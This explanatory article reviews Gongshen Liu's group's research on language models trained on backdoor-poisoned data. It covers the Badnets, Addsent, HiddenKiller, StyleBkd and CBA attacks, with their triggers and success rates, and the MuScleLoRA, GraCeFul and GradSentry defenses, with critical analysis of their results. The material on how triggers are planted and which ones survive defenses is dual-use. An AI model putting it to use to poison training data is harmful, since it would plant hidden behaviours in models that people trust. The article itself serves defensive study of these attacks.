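# Gongshen Liu's group on defending language models trained on backdoor-poisoned data

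## What a backdoor is, and why a model learns it faster than its task

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give an output an attacker chose whenever a trigger (a particular word, sentence, syntax or style) appears in the input. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. Suppose a company trains a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and an attacker has secretly added a few hundred reviews to its training data that contain the nonsense word "cf" and are labelled "positive". The model may then rate any review with "cf" as positive, even if the rest is damning. The company's tests would probably miss this, since ordinary reviews do not contain "cf".

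*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) observes that leaving data hosting and training to third-party platforms has become a standard way to cut costs, and that this gives attackers an opportunity. The survey comes from Gongshen Liu's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and its journal version appeared in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. Zongru Wu is the first author of the group's two main 2024 papers, and Zhuosheng Zhang and Liu are the corresponding authors of both. The earlier paper, *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), studies how models learn backdoors and uses the findings to derive a training method, MuScleLoRA. The later paper, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative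 Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), presents GraCeFul, which removes poisoned samples before training, as does the newer *GradSentry* (2026).

### The attacker, the defender and the tests

Both 2024 papers assume the same situation. The attacker picks a trigger, inserts it into some of the samples in an ordinary dataset, and replaces the correct outputs of those samples with the attacker's own. The attacker then mixes the poisoned samples back in with the clean ones, publishes the whole dataset on an open platform, and has no influence after that. The defender downloads the dataset without knowing which samples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like, but controls every step of the training.

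Ordinary training is enough to plant the backdoor. It minimizes the total error over all samples, and a model can bring that total close to zero only by fitting both the clean and the poisoned samples. The model therefore learns a clean mapping from each ordinary input to its correct output, and a backdoor mapping from any input with the trigger to the attacker's output. An attacker could also publish a model whose weights already contain a backdoor, but Wu and colleagues leave that case to further research.

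A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tried six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset, and four of them succeeded nearly every time with 0.5% of the training images poisoned. Liu's group mostly uses a poison ratio (the poisoned share of the training samples) of 0.1, or 10%. In SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews with 6,920 training samples, that is 692 reviews, which is a lot for an attacker to place.

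Two numbers describe how well a defense works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output, and it should be low. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and it should stay high. For classifiers, Cheng and colleagues count only triggered inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target, since a model without a backdoor would normally rate a positive review positive too. For models that write free text, Wu and colleagues count an answer only if it matches the expected string exactly, so their figures for question answering are lower bounds.

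Defenses that filter the training data are also measured by recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags, precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A filter that flags all the poisoned samples and an equal number of clean ones has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67.

Five attacks recur in the group's tests. The first four success rates below are for BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on SST-2 without any defense. The fifth is for Llama-2-7B, a larger text-generating model, on trivia questions from FreebaseQA.

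| Attack | Trigger | Success rate with no defense |
|---|---|---|
| Badnets | The rare words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq", at random positions | 94.63% |
| Addsent | The sentence "I watch this 3D movie", at a random position | 99.89% |
| HiddenKiller | A paraphrase of the whole text into one fixed syntax, with a subordinate clause at the front | 93.53% |
| StyleBkd | A paraphrase of the whole text into the style of the Bible | 77.19% |
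| CBA (composite backdoor attack) | The words "consider" and "done", in two separate parts of the prompt | 95.35% |

Clean accuracy on SST-2 was about 91% under each of the four attacks, so a developer would have noticed nothing odd from that number alone. HiddenKiller and StyleBkd are harder to spot by reading than the other two, because no single word reveals them. In the question-answering tests, the attacker's output is also less blatant than a wrong label, because the model gives its normal answer and then adds a fixed phrase inviting the user to click a malicious link.

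### Low frequencies first

Other researchers had already noticed that models learn backdoors quickly. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) separately for clean and poisoned images. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean images in the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It also tended to drop faster for stronger attacks. Naibin Gu and colleagues reported the same kind of gap for a language model in 2023.

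Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the backdoor task being easier. A normal dataset contains some hard examples that take many epochs to fit, whereas an attacker adds an explicit link between one recurring pattern and one class. Wu and colleagues give a more exact account of "easy", based on a regularity in how neural networks learn.

In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that networks often fit the low-frequency part of a function first and the high-frequency part later. In their simplest example, a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x) first produces output resembling sin(x), the slower wave, and picks up the faster one later. By contrast, the Jacobi method, an iterative technique for solving systems of equations, removes high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues attribute the networks' low-frequency bias to the smoothness of common activation functions, the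 nonlinear functions that a network applies between its layers.

Xu and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, use "frequency" to mean how quickly a mapping's output changes as its input changes. A mapping is low-frequency if nearby inputs get similar outputs, and it has high-frequency parts if a small change in the input can flip the output. This differs from frequency in an image, where sharp edges produce high frequencies because brightness changes quickly from one pixel to the next.

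Together, the two lines of work suggest that the Frequency Principle may explain why models learn the backdoor mapping sooner than the clean mapping, if the backdoor mapping has a lower frequency.

### How to measure the frequency of a backdoor

A Fourier transform splits a function into waves of different frequencies, but doing this directly takes far too much computation when the input has thousands of dimensions. Xu and colleagues had developed a substitute, which Wu and colleagues adapted to text.

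A language model's embedding layer replaces every token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers. Wu and colleagues first join the lists for a whole review into one long vector, so that the distance between two reviews is defined. They assume that the embeddings stay fixed during training, because these change little in practice.

Next comes the split. For review i, the low-frequency part of the model's output is a weighted average of the outputs y(j) over the reviews j in the dataset, review i included:

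low(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) · y(j) / Σⱼ w(i,j), where w(i,j) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2δ)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between the two reviews, and δ sets how far the average reaches; Wu and colleagues fix it at 4.0. Near reviews count for much and distant ones for almost nothing. The high-frequency part is whatever the average leaves over:

high(i) = y(i) − low(i)

Dividing the size of each part by the size of the whole output gives a low-frequency ratio and a high-frequency ratio. The two need not add up to 1, because they are ratios of vector lengths. To track learning, Wu and colleagues split the correct labels in the same way and compute a relative error for each frequency part. This error is the distance between the model's part and the labels' part, divided by the size of the labels' part.

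They ran this on BERT as it trained on poisoned SST-2, once with the Badnets words as triggers and once with the Addsent sentence. Both mappings were mostly low-frequency, as expected from the Frequency Principle, but the backdoor mapping's low-frequency ratio stayed near 1.0 throughout, above that of the clean mapping. The clean mapping's high-frequency ratio grew gradually during training, while the backdoor's was typically about two orders of magnitude smaller. The backdoor's low-frequency error fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly to a small value, while the clean mapping's declined slowly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor converges faster because of its stronger bias towards low frequencies.

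### How much of this follows from the definition

A toy case with three reviews shows what the ratios measure. Each review is about 2.35 from the other two. With δ at 4.0, each review has weight 1 in its own average, and each neighbor has weight 0.5. The output is a single score, +1 for positive and −1 for negative.

If the model gives all three reviews +1, the average for each is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. Nothing is left over, so the low-frequency ratio is 1 and the high-frequency ratio is 0. If the model instead gives the third review −1, the average for each of the first two is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, leaving 0.5. The average for the third is (−1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0, leaving −1. Across all three reviews, the low-frequency ratio drops to about 0.41 and the high-frequency ratio rises to about 0.71.

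The result for identical outputs does not depend on the distances or on δ, since a weighted average of equal numbers is always that number. And in a classification dataset every poisoned sample has the same label. So if the average for a poisoned review runs over poisoned reviews alone, a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly and scores them all alike must show a low-frequency ratio of 1 and a high-frequency ratio of 0. That would be so whatever the trigger was and however the model had learned it. The clean mapping has two labels to tell apart and cannot score the same way. (The high-frequency error runs into trouble too: its denominator, the high-frequency part of constant labels, is zero.)

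Wu and colleagues do not make fully clear whether the average runs over poisoned reviews alone. Their appendix defines it over "the entire dataset", but their account of the experiment separates the two mappings by using the clean data for one and the poisoned data for the other. The toy case gives some reason to think the average covers only poisoned reviews. If the first two reviews contain the trigger and the third is clean and negative, including the third in the average makes both ratios for the triggered pair 0.5, which is far from the reported pattern. The average could still cover the whole dataset if poisoned reviews lie so far from clean ones in the embedding space that the two groups hardly affect each other.

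A backdoor looks smooth, or "low-frequency," only when one compares triggered inputs with each other. Adding the trigger to a clean input can change the model's output abruptly. For example, inserting the trigger "cf" into a scathing review is a small edit, but it flips the output from negative to positive. By Xu and colleagues' definition, a mapping that does this has high-frequency parts.

Sample size is a further complication. Each review is part of its own average, so the fewer neighbors it has, the more its own output dominates and the closer the low-frequency ratio gets to 1, whatever the mapping. At the group's usual poison ratio, there are nine clean reviews for every poisoned one, so an average restricted to poisoned reviews draws on far fewer of them. Xu and colleagues checked their results over a wide range of δ, which would show whether such effects matter, but Wu and colleagues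 report only one value of δ.

The pilot experiment lacks two simple controls that would help. The first is to compute the ratios for a random set of clean reviews as small as the poisoned set. The second is to compute them for clean reviews that are all positive, which have a constant label but no backdoor. If the low-frequency ratio for the all-positive reviews also stayed near 1.0, the ratio would be measuring the sameness of the labels and could not by itself explain anything about backdoors.

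None of this affects the evidence that models learn backdoors quickly. The definition of a backdoor mapping doesn't require a network to fit it early, so the falling errors on BERT and the falling losses on CIFAR-10 could have come out otherwise. The loss curves also don't involve the Fourier step. The fast convergence is therefore well supported, at least for the attacks people have tried, and the frequency account is one plausible explanation. Constant outputs may be what makes a backdoor easy to learn, as that account holds, but testing this would require an attack with more varied outputs. In the question-answering attacks, only the added phrase is constant and the answer before it varies, yet Wu and colleagues still describe the backdoor as a "simple many-to-one mapping".

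Learning speed alone is not a good filter. Li and colleagues note that their loss curves are averages, that some poisoned images keep a high loss, and that many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. Discarding whatever the model learns first would therefore miss some poisoned images, and a few of the attacks they studied still work with 50 or 100 of them.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to subtler triggers. The pilot tested only inserted words and an inserted sentence, the two kinds of trigger that are easiest to learn. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues plot the errors for HiddenKiller on Llama-2, where the backdoor converges rapidly late in training even under a partial version of their defense. They give no such measurement for StyleBkd. After seeing the success rates, they guessed that a style trigger produces a higher-frequency backdoor, which would explain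 why it is harder both to plant in BERT and to suppress.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily escape by making a backdoor slower to learn, because such a backdoor would either work less well or need more poison. Two of their nine attacks somewhat slowed the drop in loss, and they cite one of these as an example of a weaker attack. The style trigger's 77.19% success rate on BERT is consistent with this argument, but on Llama-2 the same trigger reached 98.58%, about as high as the others. Larger models seem to learn subtle triggers well enough to serve the attacker, but nobody in this line of work has measured whether they also learn the style trigger unusually early.

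## Training on the poisoned data while holding the backdoor back: MuScleLoRA

If a model learns a backdoor sooner than its task, a defender who has to train on poisoned data can try to slow the learning of the backdoor or speed up the learning of the task. MuScleLoRA (multi-scale low-rank adaptation) attempts both. It keeps every sample in the dataset but limits how much of the model can change during training, rescales signals inside the part that does change, and moves each update closer to the one that a small set of trusted samples would produce.

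### Less room to learn

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, had already tried limiting capacity on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They froze the model and generated all the trainable adjustments from one narrow bottleneck. In one version, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the success rate of trigger words on SST-2 from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A syntax trigger still succeeded 42.11% of the time, even with a bottleneck of 1.

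Zhu and colleagues' explanation is hard to reconcile with the premise of MuScleLoRA. They found that the model learned to rate reviews first and picked up the trigger words later, so a tight limit stops training before the model learns the backdoor. They attribute the contrast with Li and colleagues' image models to pre-training and a low learning rate. That can't be the full explanation, because BERT is pre-trained too. But both findings could be true, because the two groups measured different things. A pre-trained model may need only a little training to classify most reviews correctly, long before its outputs match the labels closely, whereas it has to learn the backdoor from scratch but then finishes learning it quickly.

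Wu and colleagues use ordinary LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, L and R, whose product is added to it. A typical attention matrix in BERT-base is 768 by 768, so a rank of 8 means training 12,288 numbers per matrix instead of 589,824. Zhu and colleagues had warned that LoRA is too weak a restriction because it limits each matrix separately and not the model as a whole. The later tests support this, since with LoRA alone, the Addsent trigger still worked 96.16% of the time on SST-2.

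### Scaling factors

The second change applies to the LoRA module in the model's penultimate layer. For an input x, that layer computes

h = W₀x + R(Lx ⊙ S)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and S is a fixed list of scaling factors. For BERT-base, S is [1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28].

The idea comes from neural networks for solving differential equations. A network struggles to learn sin(28x) because it changes quickly with x. If the network instead receives u = 28x as its input, it only has to learn sin(u), which changes slowly with u. Wu and colleagues reason that using several scalings in parallel should turn the faster-varying parts of the clean mapping into slower ones, which the model learns more readily. Scaling should help less with the backdoor mapping, which is already low-frequency.

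A simpler explanation is that S may work mainly as a higher learning rate for one layer. Its factors can be folded into L, so the scaled module can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary LoRA of the same rank, and only the training differs. Under plain gradient descent, a factor s multiplies the gradient by s and then multiplies the effect of the resulting change by s again, so a component with a factor of 28 moves 784 times as far as one with a factor of 1. Wu and colleagues varied the learning rate of the complete method on BERT-large and found that too low a rate underfits the task and too high a rate lets the model learn the backdoor. They did not test raising the rate of this layer alone with the scaling removed, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

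### Steering by trusted samples

The third change needs clean auxiliary data: 96 samples for BERT and RoBERTa, 128 for the larger models. At each step, the defender computes a gradient g from a batch of untrusted data and a gradient g_c from a batch of trusted data, then projects the first onto the second:

g_a = (|g·g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

The update mixes this aligned gradient with a share μ of the original:

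ĝ = (1 − μ)g_a + μg

Suppose a model has two weights, the untrusted batch gives the gradient g = (3, −1), and the trusted batch gives g_c = (0, 1). The gradients have opposite signs for the second weight, and g·g_c is −1. An ordinary projection of g onto g_c would give (0, −1), which points opposite to g_c. The absolute value reverses it, so g_a = (0, 1). With μ = 0.1, the update is 0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.3, 0.8). The first component falls from 3 in g to 0.3 in the update because the trusted gradient is zero for that weight.

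That change might have been the backdoor, or something useful that the trusted batch didn't cover. To recover some of the useful changes, MuScleLoRA raises μ steadily during training from 0 to a maximum, which is 0.1 for BERT and RoBERTa.

### How much of the attack is left

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four classification datasets: SST-2, HSOL (hate speech), Lingspam (spam email) and AG News (news on four topics). The table shows the remaining attack success rate, in percent, and the average clean accuracy without and with the defense. GPT2-XL is a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters.

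| Model and data | Badnets | Addsent | HiddenKiller | StyleBkd | Mean | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 12.94 | 18.97 | 25.11 | 33.22 | 22.6 | 91.3 → 87.2 |
| BERT-base, HSOL | 24.31 | 2.74 | 13.45 | 10.63 | 12.8 | 93.1 → 86.2 |
| BERT-base, Lingspam | 0 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 4.28 | 1.4 | 99.4 → 93.0 |
| BERT-base, AG News | 2.35 | 3.90 | 17.02 | 2.67 | 6.5 | 92.6 → 87.4 |
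| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 17.98 | 9.32 | 18.42 | 34.10 | 20.0 | 94.2 → 90.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 10.64 | 13.92 | 26.86 | 39.03 | 22.6 | 95.6 → 94.5 |

The paper's main claim is that MuScleLoRA lowers the average attack success rate to below 15% across multiple datasets. This holds for BERT-base, where the mean over all sixteen cases is about 10.8%, though one of those attacks, Badnets on Lingspam, worked only 3.31% of the time without any defense. On SST-2 alone, the mean is about 22.6% for both BERT-base and Llama-2-7B. Wu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on no other dataset.

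Even a classifier with no backdoor would have an attack success rate above zero, because it mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones, and the test counts each such mistake on a triggered review as a success for the attacker. Under Badnets, the defended BERT got 13.5% of ordinary SST-2 reviews wrong, so its remaining attack success rate of 12.94% is no sign of a surviving backdoor. On AG News, an error rate of about 12%, spread evenly over three wrong topics, would put about 4% of articles in the attacker's topic, and three of the four attacks succeed no more often than that. Llama-2 looks worse by this standard, because it got only 5 to 6% of ordinary reviews wrong while the attacks still succeeded 11 to 39% of the time.

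A fairer baseline would be the error rate of a cleanly trained model on the triggered texts, which Wu and colleagues do not report. This baseline matters most for HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, because rewriting a whole review may blur its sentiment. StyleBkd still has a success rate of 33 to 39% on SST-2 for BERT-base, GPT2-XL and Llama-2. The higher frequency that Wu and colleagues suspect for this trigger fits the other results poorly, because the attack's success rate drops to 2.67% on AG News and to 12.39% on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large. The RoBERTa-large result also counts against blurred sentiment as a full explanation, since that model evidently still classified most of the Bible-style reviews correctly.

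Rival defenses mostly did worse on these attacks. The exception on BERT-base was CUBE, which clusters samples by the model's internal states, discards the outliers and retrains. It cut StyleBkd's success rate to 22.43% on SST-2.

### Which part does the work

The Addsent attack on AG News shows the division of labor most clearly.

| Training method (BERT-base) | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
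| No defense | 100% | 92.75% |
| LoRA only | 100% | 89.05% |
| Gradient alignment only | 100% | 92.65% |
| LoRA and scaling | 99.94% | 89.55% |
| LoRA and gradient alignment | 4.07% | 84.85% |
| All three | 3.90% | 87.72% |

Neither LoRA nor gradient alignment weakens the attack here by itself, but together they almost eliminate it. A likely reason is that alignment still lets through up to a tenth of the original gradient. Over ten epochs, that is enough to plant the backdoor when every weight can change, but not when LoRA limits the updates.

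Scaling does little to block the backdoor and mainly recovers lost accuracy on the task. Across the two datasets in the ablation, adding it to the other two parts raised clean accuracy by 1.6 to 7.2 points. On SST-2 it also lowered attack success, for example from 24.89% to 12.94% under Badnets, but with HiddenKiller on AG News it raised attack success from 8.18% to 17.02%. So the part of MuScleLoRA that derives most directly from the frequency theory contributes least to blocking the backdoor, and the learning-rate explanation also fits what it does contribute.

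### What the poisoned data teach when μ is zero

For the large models, the maximum of μ is set to 0, according to an appendix. Since μ also starts at 0, it never changes, and every update is g_a.

As the equation is written, g_a always points along g_c, and the untrusted data affect only its length, a consequence the paper does not discuss. In the example above, replacing g = (3, −1) with (300, −1) would leave the update at (0, 1). When Llama-2 is trained on SST-2, the 128 trusted samples therefore set the direction of every step, and the thousands of other reviews affect only its size.

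The paper's ablations omit an obvious comparison, which is training the same model on the 128 clean samples alone. If that worked as well, the defender could discard the poisoned dataset without processing it. The project's code page, *The code implementation of MuScleLoRA*, doesn't provide the comparison either and is marked only as a work in progress.

The only evidence comes from BERT-large, and it is mixed. More auxiliary samples gave higher accuracy and lower attack success, as one would expect if the model learns much of the task from those samples. But setting the maximum of μ too low left the model underfitted, so the untrusted gradient seems useful for a model of that size. It may matter less for Llama-2, because Llama-2 starts with more knowledge of sentiment.

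The same reasoning makes the remaining attack success on Llama-2 harder to explain. A model updated only along clean gradients cannot learn what a trigger means, so the 39.03% attack success rate under StyleBkd would have to come from ordinary misclassification of unusual text, unless the implementation differs from the equation. For example, Wu and colleagues may have trained the new classification layers they attached to Llama-2 without gradient alignment.

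### Question answering

MuScleLoRA did much worse in the group's own later tests. For the GraCeFul paper, Wu and colleagues ran it on four question-answering datasets with Llama-2-7B. WebQA and FreebaseQA contain only questions, while NQ and CoQA include a passage with each question. The accuracy figures for the two trained models are from the Badnets runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, MuScleLoRA | Attack success left: Badnets / Addsent / CBA |
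|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 29.33% | 47.19% | 22.83% | 1.52% / 0.09% / 0.83% |
| FreebaseQA | 54.80% | 63.45% | 39.85% | 0% / 0% / 0.05% |
| NQ | 59.55% | 74.25% | 66.30% | 82.70% / 79.10% / 11.85% |
| CoQA | 64.66% | 70.68% | 63.05% | 85.54% / 71.91% / 77.11% |

On questions without passages, MuScleLoRA removes the backdoor but also much of the model's ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method constrains training too strictly for this kind of task. The defended model scores below the untrained Llama-2 on three of the four datasets. On questions with passages, accuracy falls less, but most of the attacks still work. Results on Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, follow the same pattern.

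These numbers can't come from the setting in the appendix, at least not as written. Clean samples don't contain the phrase about a malicious link, so a model trained with μ = 0 could not learn it, let alone produce it word for word 82.70% of the time. Either μ was above zero in these runs, some weights were left out of the alignment, or poisoned samples got into the auxiliary set. The paper doesn't give the values of μ or S for these runs.

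The method is also slow. Training on poisoned CoQA took 849 minutes, against 252 without a defense, partly because each step needs two gradients.

An outside group reports a milder version of the same trade-off. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on instruction samples, 20% of which were poisoned. The triggers included the phrases "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", and the attacks either slanted the tone of the answer or made the model refuse. MuScleLoRA cut attack success from 86–99% to 13.7–21.8%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 5 to 16 points.

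Jin and colleagues, who were promoting a rival defense, ran MuScleLoRA with S = [1, 2, …, 9] and a maximum μ of 0.1. Wu and colleagues use those values for BERT-large, but for Llama-2 they use S = [1, 2, 3, 4] and a maximum μ of 0. The test therefore shows how MuScleLoRA performs without retuning, and better settings might have preserved more accuracy.

### Choosing settings without seeing the backdoor

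A defender needs trusted samples before using MuScleLoRA. Wu and colleagues drew theirs from the validation set and suggest that labeling a few dozen by hand is easy. Taking the samples from the untrusted training data would be a mistake, because at a poison ratio of 0.1, a random 128 would include about 13 poisoned ones. With μ at 0, those would help set the direction of every update.

Trusted samples from a related source can serve instead. When Wu and colleagues replaced the SST-2 samples with longer film reviews from IMDB, attack success on BERT-base rose by only one or two points. They describe the effect as small in general, but on BERT-large the rate for HiddenKiller rose from 17.54% to 30.15%, and for StyleBkd from 21.16% to 33.88%. (Addsent fell, from 27.30% to 20.72%.)

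Choosing S is harder. The paper uses smaller factors for larger models but offers no formula, and on BERT-large both accuracy and attack success fluctuated with the choice of S. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the defender has to find a suitable S by training beforehand. They could compare choices by attack success because they had planted the triggers, but a real defender doesn't know the trigger and can compare choices only by clean accuracy.

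That leaves the more dangerous failure undetected. When the method is too strict, as on FreebaseQA, accuracy collapses and the defender notices. On NQ, the defended model beat the untrained one by almost seven points and would have looked like a modest success, but the Badnets trigger still worked four times out of five. Defenders could partly check for this by planting a harmless backdoor of their own and seeing whether the training suppresses it, though success against an inserted word would be little evidence of success against a trigger based on syntax or style.

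The group itself seems to have moved on: *GradSentry* compares its results with four other defenses and leaves MuScleLoRA out.

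## Finding and removing poisoned samples before training: GraCeFul and GradSentry

A defender who could identify the poisoned samples could delete them and train normally, without MuScleLoRA's restrictions. CUBE, the clustering defense from 2022, tries to do this, but it must first train the model on the poisoned data for one epoch to get the internal states it clusters. GraCeFul doesn't need this step because it examines, before any training starts, how each sample would change the model.

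### How GraCeFul sorts the samples

Wu and colleagues start with the per-sample gradient, the change that training on one sample alone would make to the model's weights. They compute it only for the output layer, the last weight matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B this matrix has 32,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns, so each sample's gradient contains about 131 million numbers.

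GraCeFul then applies a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites this grid of numbers as a sum of slow and fast cosine waves. It keeps the slowest eighth in each direction, about 2 million numbers or 1/64 of the total. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which samples differ most, reduces these to 32. Hierarchical clustering then merges the most similar samples step by step until two groups remain, with similarity measured by the angle between their lists of 32 numbers. GraCeFul discards the smaller group, on the assumption that an attacker who wants to stay hidden poisons only a small part of the data.

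The method needs access to the model's weights and a lot of memory. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the retained part of the gradient takes about 8 megabytes per sample, or 41 gigabytes for 5,000 samples.

### Results with a tenth of the data poisoned

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on the same four question-answering datasets and three attacks (Badnets, Addsent and CBA) on which MuScleLoRA did poorly. After filtering, the attack success rate was 0% in all twelve runs on each of Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The table gives the Badnets results for Llama-2-7B, in percent.

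| Dataset | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | CUBE F1 | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, CUBE | Accuracy, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 87.35 | 93.25 | 49.93 | 47.19 | 38.09 | 45.72 |
| FreebaseQA | 100 | 100 | 39.12 | 63.45 | 60.45 | 63.55 |
| NQ | 99.40 | 99.70 | 69.88 | 74.25 | 72.70 | 73.25 |
| CoQA | 100 | 100 | 33.48 | 70.68 | 66.87 | 71.89 |

CUBE also reduced attack success to 0% and found every poisoned sample, but it flagged far too many clean ones. On FreebaseQA, its perfect recall and F1 of 39.12% imply a precision of about 24%, so it discarded roughly 1,560 of the 4,500 clean samples along with the 500 poisoned ones. Its worst case was Addsent on NQ, where it discarded about two-thirds of the clean data and accuracy fell from 72.29% to 65.10%. GraCeFul's figures in the table imply a precision of 100% on all four datasets, so it discarded no clean samples.

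On CoQA, filtering took 40 minutes with GraCeFul and 114 with CUBE. Including training, CUBE took 234 minutes and GraCeFul 274, but CUBE was faster only because it had discarded about 44% of the clean samples, which left less data to train on.

### The poisoned samples that slipped through

Detection was weakest on WebQA. At a poison ratio of 0.1, 340 of its 3,401 training samples are poisoned. Under the Badnets attack, GraCeFul caught about 297 of them and missed 43. The model then trained on the remaining 3,104 samples, including those 43, but never completed an answer with the malicious phrase.

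A defender should not count on that outside WebQA. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team led from Beihang University, tested GraCeFul on translation and question answering with poison ratios of 1 to 5%. On one set of 10,000 translation samples, it found 83.8% of those poisoned with rare words, not far below its recall on WebQA. That leaves only 16 to 81 missed samples, depending on the poison ratio, yet the attack succeeded 61.6% of the time.

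A likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times that of Wu and colleagues, so each surviving poisoned sample probably had more effect on the model. The tasks and triggers also differed. A filter can miss an eighth of the poisoned samples and still yield an attack success rate of 0% in the group's tests, so that result doesn't prove that a filter caught them all.

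GraCeFul's results also varied widely in the outside tests. On another translation dataset, it found 97.6% of the samples with a syntax trigger but only 34.0% of those with a combination of trigger words. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to noise and its assumption that there is only one trigger, since the samples from an attack with several triggers may not form a single group.

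### GradSentry: a score for each sample

GradSentry, which the group released in May 2026, starts from the same output-layer gradient but does not compare samples with one another. It takes the first eighth of the rows and columns, without any cosine transform, and computes the singular values of this smaller matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column by one row, and the singular values give the strengths of those patterns. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest and divides each by their total, so that the resulting shares p₁ to p₁₆ add up to 1. The score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

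score = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16

The score is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. GradSentry flags samples with high scores as poisoned. To set the threshold, it fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and looks for the valley between a peak at low scores and a peak at high scores. If there is no clear valley, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

*GradSentry* reports tests on the same four datasets and adds StyleBkd, the Bible-style attack. On Llama-2-7B, the method found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and attack success was always 0%. F1 was above 97% on three datasets but only 70 to 73% on WebQA, where the method also discarded about 250 to 300 of the 3,061 clean samples. Accuracy still stayed within two points of the undefended model's. Filtering took 99 to 209 seconds per dataset, compared with 194 to 584 for GraCeFul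 on the same kind of hardware.

GraCeFul's results in the Addsent test on FreebaseQA are odd. Its recall and F1 were perfect, so the model should have trained on all of the clean data and none of the poison. But the results table lists an attack success rate of 0.30% and an accuracy almost eight points below the undefended model's. The two sets of numbers may come from different runs.

The main advantage over GraCeFul appears when the poison ratio changes. *GradSentry* varies it from 1% to 90% and reports 100% recall throughout. At ratios of 5% or less, its average F1 was 82.38%, well above the two clustering methods. At ratios above 50%, it was 98.82%, while GraCeFul and CUBE fell to 50% or lower. GraCeFul has to fail there, however well it separates the groups: it always discards the smaller one, so once most samples are poisoned, it throws out the clean data and keeps the poison. (A high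 F1 is easy to get at the top of this range. With 90% of the data poisoned, a filter that flags everything scores 0.95.)

GradSentry also kept its perfect recall against an attacker who knew the method and tried to evade it, though the paper leaves testing against stronger evasion attempts to future work.

### When nothing is poisoned

Most datasets that a defender checks will presumably be clean, and a filter should leave those intact. GraCeFul cannot, because it always splits the data into two groups and discards one. An appendix to *GradSentry* reports how much of each dataset the three filters keep when it contains no poison, and the shares they discard can be calculated from those figures.

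| Clean dataset | Discarded by CUBE | Discarded by GraCeFul | Discarded by GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.5% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

On WebQA, GraCeFul discards about 1,617 of 3,401 clean samples. The figure for CoQA agrees well with the outside tests, in which GraCeFul flagged 17 to 21% of the clean CoQA samples when little of the data was poisoned. At a poison ratio of 0.1, the difference between poisoned and clean samples is evidently the largest in the dataset, and GraCeFul's two groups split along it. With little or no poison, they split along some other difference among the clean samples.

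GradSentry does much better here, but its fallback threshold of 0.7 suits some models more than others. The threshold that best separates clean from poisoned samples is around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, and often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia-6.9B. With the latter two models, a cutoff of 0.7 might flag many more clean samples.

### What the cosine transform contributes

Wu and colleagues base GraCeFul on the frequency account of backdoors. They reason that transforming the gradients into the frequency space might reveal the difference between the backdoor and clean mappings.

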